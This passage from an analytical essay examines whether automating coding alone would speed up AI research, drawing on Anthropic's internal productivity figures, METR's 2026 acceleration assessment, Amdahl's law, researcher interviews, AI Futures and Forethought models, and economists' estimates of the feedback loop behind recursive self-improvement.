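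Results on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on maths and coding datasets that the agents had not used to develop it, while a second method worked on maths but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they did not get a clear enough signal from the larger model, so the result may not reflect a flaw in the method.

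The models in the main trial had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, which kept each training run under two hours. Runs this small allow rapid trial and error, but they favour methods that work at small scale. Approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed, and Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. An agent searching for new architectures in this way could miss those whose benefits appear only at larger scale. Cheap labour would not solve that problem, because larger runs would still take compute.

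### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested a limited form of research judgement, the choice of what to do next within an investigation. In sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

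The 64% figure comes from moments Anthropic picked because the person had chosen badly, so it does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, the researchers would have to choose badly in over two thirds of their decisions for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time.

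The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same kind of case. With 129 cases, each percentage could be off by 8 or 9 points by chance, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Nobody tried out the models' suggestions, and a Claude judge may favour plans that resemble its own. The models also didn't have to choose the problem, and Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter.

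Judgement may matter less if testing ideas takes little time and compute. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether research needs taste or just enough variety, if only the results count. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) This works well when each idea needs only a two-hour run on a small model. If each test took 10^25 FLOP, a researcher who picked the right one of the ten ideas first would save nine such runs.

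### Progress at a whole company

Agents also do a great deal of ordinary research work inside AI companies, the kind that Clark and Anthropic call "perspiration". In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

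Anthropic reports that, across the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, users of the best internal model put their own gain at about 12 times on average, and notes that the polls were informal.

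In September, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Rodriguez describes this as work that Claude does from end to end with people supervising, and says the share was close to zero earlier in the year.

None of these figures measures progress. A team could write 8 times as much code and still improve its models at the old pace if it lacked the compute to run more experiments or kept choosing poor experiments. Anthropic has found that human code review is now a bottleneck.

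The best evidence about the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the conclusions at length.

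The published part of METR's case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, after allowing for the one-off jump in ability that Mythos's much larger training run would normally bring. Rodriguez reports Ord's objection and a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

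METR's main reasons are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI assistance would have raised the pace by about two thirds from that level. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI assistance would have raised it by about 30%.

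Anthropic's position changed over the same few months. Its safety policy has a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August it reported a speedup of less than a factor of 2, although METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its September report on Opus 5.5. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based that decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

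METR's finding supports the engineering view more strongly than any single trial. Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If so, faster execution under human direction was enough to speed up progress substantially. The main caveat is that the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

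A speedup from agents is compatible with ideas being essential, so it doesn't show that past progress came mainly from execution. If a team has 20 good ideas and time to test four a year, agents that let it test eight would double its progress for two and a half years, although every gain would still depend on an idea from the list. Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position, since it says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. METR looked for signs that algorithmic progress, compute or data would run short within a year and found none, but it isn't confident, and a year is a short time if major new ideas arrive several years apart. A direct test would give agents the methods of 2016 and see whether they came up with the transformer, but today's models have all been trained on text about it.

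## What researchers and forecasting models say about automating only the coding

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, defines an automated coder as an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. It treats coding as separate from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a team start its experiments sooner, but how much the team learns from each one depends on its taste. An automated coder would probably have some taste too, but nobody knows how much.

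### What each account of past progress implies

If engineering labour limited past progress, automated coders should speed up future progress a lot. Much of the work on data, stability and efficiency consisted of writing, testing and fixing code, and automated coders would let a company do far more of this at once.

If compute were the limit, automated coders would finish the code sooner and then wait for the experiments. They could still help by reducing the compute each experiment needs, or by catching a bug before it ruins a run. But they also use chips that could run experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

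If a scarcity of good ideas has limited progress, the value of automated coders depends on how people find those ideas. A coder that can't tell which ideas are promising could still find a good one by trying thousands, if each test takes little compute and gives a clear answer. Researchers found some of the best data filters roughly this way. When tests take a lot of compute or give ambiguous results, someone has to judge which ideas to test.

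Sutton's bitter lesson, read as a claim about compute, does not support the view that automating coding alone would be enough to speed up AI progress. The lesson plays down human insight, which may seem to favour coders, but faster programmers would not have made chips arrive any sooner. It would support that view only if a shortage of engineers had slowed the use of new chips, and Sutton's four cases provide no evidence of this.

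### How much time coding takes

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports in detail on Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. The interviewees thought writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than planning research or interpreting results. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation.

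The interviewed researchers disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents that could turn a written description into working code and experiments, and their accounts of how they spent their time suggested that this could automate half or more of their work. Another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, agents write most of the code at Anthropic, so the optimists were closer on coding. Research may not speed up by the same amount. One interviewee warned that the effect could be much larger or smaller than the share of working hours suggests.

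Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, relates the two. If coding takes a share p of the time for a project and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 60% of research time, automating only the coding can make a project at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% of the work still takes as long as before.

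| Coding's share of research time | Speedup if coding is 10 times faster | Speedup if coding is free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. A researcher who writes the code for the next experiment while the current one runs would save less, because some of the coding already added no time to the project. On the other hand, the limit of 2.5 no longer holds if automated coders also shorten the remaining work. Suppose the 40% consists of 30% waiting for experiments and 10% thinking. If the coders also rewrite the experiments to finish in half the time, the remainder falls to 25% and the project goes 4 times faster.

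### What abundant labour would do with the same compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a more extreme case. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies replacing each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times faster. This would provide 900 times as much mental labour, while compute grew at its usual rate. Because the copies would have all the skills of the people they replaced, including their taste, the answers probably overestimate how much systems that can only code would speed up progress.

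The table shows how much faster each researcher thought AI would progress overall, calculated from their estimates of how long several years of normal progress would take. The last two columns show how much they expected two improvements to speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No experiment ever has bugs | Experiments run at smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
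| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% | 15 to 20% |

Forethought's overall range for how much a 900-fold increase in labour would speed up progress is 2 to 20 times. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour, that range implies a power between 0.10 and 0.44, and ten times the labour would speed up progress by only 1.3 to 2.8 times.

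Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for compute. The researchers expected automated coding to help small experiments most, since programming accounts for most of their cost. Large experiments would gain less, because teams usually find the bugs in smaller runs first.

The researchers disagreed about the value of better taste in choosing experiments. One thought that competent people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, in which case choosing better could help a great deal. They also disagreed about the long run. One expected the easy improvements to run out unless compute grew too. Another expected a shift comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought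 that abundant labour would greatly speed up the search.

Five people found through the interviewers' own contacts are a poor sample, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Still, they put surprising weight on compute for people inclined to expect fast progress. Even the highest estimate implies that 98% of the added labour would not make progress faster.

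### Where the compute goes

Estimates of compute use are consistent with what the researchers said. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, give similar proportions.

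A company that spends this much on experiments presumably values them. But the 90% combines small tests, large tests and failed runs, and there is no public breakdown. A team with better judgement might also learn as much from fewer experiments, so the figure doesn't show that experiments are irreplaceable. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

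Some experiments have to be large because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Automated coders could produce many more ideas that work in small experiments, but it would still take large experiments to find out which ones work at large scale.

For example, suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas in small runs that each use one unit of compute. Fifty look promising, and a large test of each uses 1,000 units. The small tests use 1,000 units in total and the large ones use 50,000, or about 98% of the compute. If automated coding lets the team try 10,000 ideas, it will have 500 promising ones and need ten times the compute to test them. A researcher who could rule out half of the original 50 promising ideas as unlikely to work at scale would cut the team's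 compute use almost in half. In this example, taste saves far more compute than coding does, although automated coding that cut the compute needed for each large test by a factor of ten would save even more.

### Engineering or picking the right trick

People who doubt that automating coding would help much argue that progress depends on picking the right trick and applying it to a big enough model. A wrong choice wastes an expensive training run. Even a good trick has to work with all the others in a leading company's training system. One method might need the model's internal numbers in a particular format, while another gets its speed from storing them differently. Someone who understands the whole system has to resolve the conflict. These skeptics see compute and senior researchers' attention as the scarce inputs, and think faster engineering might double the pace of progress at most.

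The sceptics also argue that AI companies have a great deal of money, so if ordinary engineering were the constraint, they would have hired more engineers until it no longer was.

Those who think automating coding alone would greatly speed up progress reply that engineering is most of the labour, that many researchers have adequate research taste, and that fast execution matters at least as much as taste. AI companies seem to agree, since they compete for good engineers about as hard as for research scientists. AI would provide competent engineers who work ten times faster than people, around the clock and at little cost, which companies cannot get by hiring. Adding more people is a poor substitute for speed when each step depends on the one before. Engineers can also ease the shortage of compute by making experiments simpler to run and reducing the compute they use.

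The two sides are partly answering different questions, since someone can believe both that engineering is most of the labour and that compute limits the pace. Automating coding could multiply the output of research labour by ten without multiplying progress by ten, because labour is only one input. The sceptics' weakest argument is the one about hiring, which assumes that a company can speed up research by adding people. Their point about senior researchers is harder to answer. If the same few people have to decide on every large experiment, faster engineering will leave more experiments waiting for them.

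Even so, AI doesn't need good taste to speed up the people who have it. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists tasks that AI could do to help researchers learn sooner whether an idea worked, such as writing code from loose instructions, watching experiments and checking results for anomalies. These tasks take a lot of time, and companies can train models on them because success is fairly easy to judge. Taste is harder to train because it may take a long time to find out whether an idea was good. According to the post, tests of fully autonomous research are therefore likely to be a poor guide to how quickly a company is speeding up. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fits this view, since most of it occurred with people directing the work.

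### Whether larger experiments make ideas easier to find

Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms argues that larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. If so, the case for the importance of research taste is weaker. A new method usually starts at a disadvantage because its first version is clumsy, but an advantage that grows with compute can eventually outweigh this.

The transformer's lead over the LSTM illustrates this. Suppose a poorly built first version of the transformer needs ten times the compute of a well-built one to reach the same loss. The table uses the slopes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and a lead of 6 for a well-built transformer at 10^15 FLOP. The last column shows how many tests of each size a team could run with 10^22 FLOP.

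| Compute per test (FLOP) | Clumsy transformer's gain over the LSTM | Tests the team can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.3 | 10 million |
| 10^17 | 1.3 | 100,000 |
| 10^20 | 12 | 100 |

At the smallest size, the new design looks three times worse than the old one, and only a researcher unusually confident in it would continue. At the middle size, it looks slightly better, but that could easily be luck. At the largest size, the improvement is obvious, but the team can test only 100 ideas at that size.

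Larger experiments replace taste only if a company has the compute to run enough of them. If its compute grows a thousandfold, it can test as many ideas as before, each at a thousand times the size, and more good ideas will stand out. If compute stays fixed while coders generate ten times as many candidates, it has to test them at a smaller size or choose among them, and choosing well takes taste. Forethought's argument therefore makes a much stronger case for coders while compute is growing than if it stops growing.

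A team can reduce this problem by testing each idea at several small sizes and checking whether its disadvantage shrinks. In the table, the clumsy transformer improves from 0.3 to 1.3 between the first two sizes, and that trend is informative even though the first result is bad. An automated coder could do this routinely for every idea. But the method depends on trends that continue at larger sizes, and Paino warns that many do not.

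Forethought also explains why scale-dependence doesn't give a clear forecast for research with fixed compute. Past progress would have been slower without growing training runs, which suggests that future progress would be slower if they stopped growing. But each new level of compute may make a different set of methods worthwhile, and the number of good methods at one level is a poor guide to the number at the next. If compute first grew to 10^32 FLOP per run and then stopped, coders might find many useful methods that nobody had been able to test before.

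### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, estimated that AI research would progress 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, which matches the best engineers at any coding task while being faster and cheaper. It estimated that research would progress 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make research 5 times faster only if coding takes 80% of research time, or if the coders also shorten the other work.

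The same forecasters had expected a great deal from automated coders, but their next model, from December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. With median parameters, the date moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, especially to smaller speedups before coding is fully automated, and less of it to new evidence about AI systems.

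The newer model has three stages. In the first, coding becomes fully automated. In the second, AI research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and AI can then do all the research. The length of this stage depends on how much taste the AI coders start with, how fast it improves, and how much coding can speed up research before compute for experiments runs short. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people.

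Further improvements in coding matter less and less in later stages because the project has limited compute for experiments. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the last, even if coding and compute stop improving. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it happens in 38% of simulations.

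In the model, automated coders speed up research, but lasting acceleration usually depends on research taste. This result follows largely from assumptions, since only some of the parameters come from data and the forecasters chose the rest by intuition. Lifland also points out that the model leaves out the possibility that a project with vast amounts of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need more labour and less compute. That would make coders more valuable than the model implies.

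METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model for being so sensitive to its parameters. Changing the one that controls whether it gets easier or harder to double the length of tasks AI can complete can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model is simpler partly because it doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. It can therefore forecast when AI will do nearly all of the research, but not what would happen if AI could do only the coding.

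### The returns to research effort

Economists and forecasters often summarize the productivity of research in one number, r, called the return to research. Doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

If AI does all the research and better software produces proportionally more AI labour, successive doublings of accumulated research effort get faster only when r is above 1. With an r of 1.5, one doubling multiplies AI labour by 2.8. The next doubling takes twice as much effort, but the larger workforce completes it in 71% of the time the previous one took, and each later doubling is faster again. This acceleration is the software intelligence explosion that some researchers expect. With an r of 0.7, AI labour grows only 1.6-fold and the next doubling takes 23% longer. Published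 estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

An r above 1 is not enough for automated coders to produce sustained acceleration, because the calculation assumes that the whole research workforce grows with the software. If people still choose the experiments, the supply of human judgement stays roughly fixed while other work speeds up, so choosing experiments takes up a growing share of the remaining time. Automated coders would then give research a large boost that levels off, unless they also learned to choose experiments well or made that judgement less necessary.

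Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that existing estimates of r need two corrections, which work in opposite directions. Some of them assume that software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and he now believes the rate is closer to 10-fold. If research effort grew 3-fold a year over the same period, this raises r from 1 to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. (He says that the estimates should rise several-fold, though the growth rates alone give only about two.)

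His other correction is for training compute. The estimates credit research effort with gains that came partly from using the same methods in larger training runs. If larger runs produced half of the 10-fold yearly gain, measured in logarithms, research produced only a 3.2-fold gain and r falls back to about 1.05. The half is invented, but it shows how easily the second correction could cancel the first.

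Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, but still possible. He estimates a roughly 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year if AI research is automated. Data is an important exception to his argument, because better practice environments for reinforcement learning may raise capability without larger training runs. If most progress now comes from data, automating only the coding might achieve more than the history of architectures suggests.

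### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, examines what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. It describes a loop in which better AI produces more research, more research produces more efficient software, and more efficient software produces better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these three links, multiplied together, exceed 1.

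They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the cycle of AI improving AI research to sustain itself, one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They assume a return to research of about 1, so 15% more research effort makes software about 15% more efficient. That adds about 6.5 × 0.15, or roughly one point, which is enough to start the cycle again.

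They compare this threshold with a rough estimate from recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold productivity gain, which works out to 9% per point over those 16 points, well below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is probably too high, but they also expect each new point to raise productivity more than the last.

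The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. With Ho's estimate of 10-fold yearly progress, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. But the 9% applies only to labour productivity, and research also needs compute. If labour counts for a third of research inputs, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of training models, then quadrupling labour productivity multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point, which is below either threshold. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

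Their model also shows how the speedup from automating coding might fade. Suppose training depends on two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use to zero would double overall efficiency, but any further gain would have to come from the other process. This is the same Amdahl's law that the earlier example applied to researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with new architectures. Progress could therefore be rapid at first, then slow once the easily checked parts are nearly as good as they can be.

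Such a burst would be hard to tell from lasting acceleration while it was happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, points out that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible. A measured doubling in the pace of research is therefore weak evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating.

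The length of each cycle of the feedback loop matters as well as the loop's strength. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Automated coders can shorten the programming part of each cycle. If a cycle includes two months of programming and four months of experiments and training, instant coding cuts it from six months to four. Further cuts would have to come from using more chips, needing fewer experiments, or designing experiments that need less compute.
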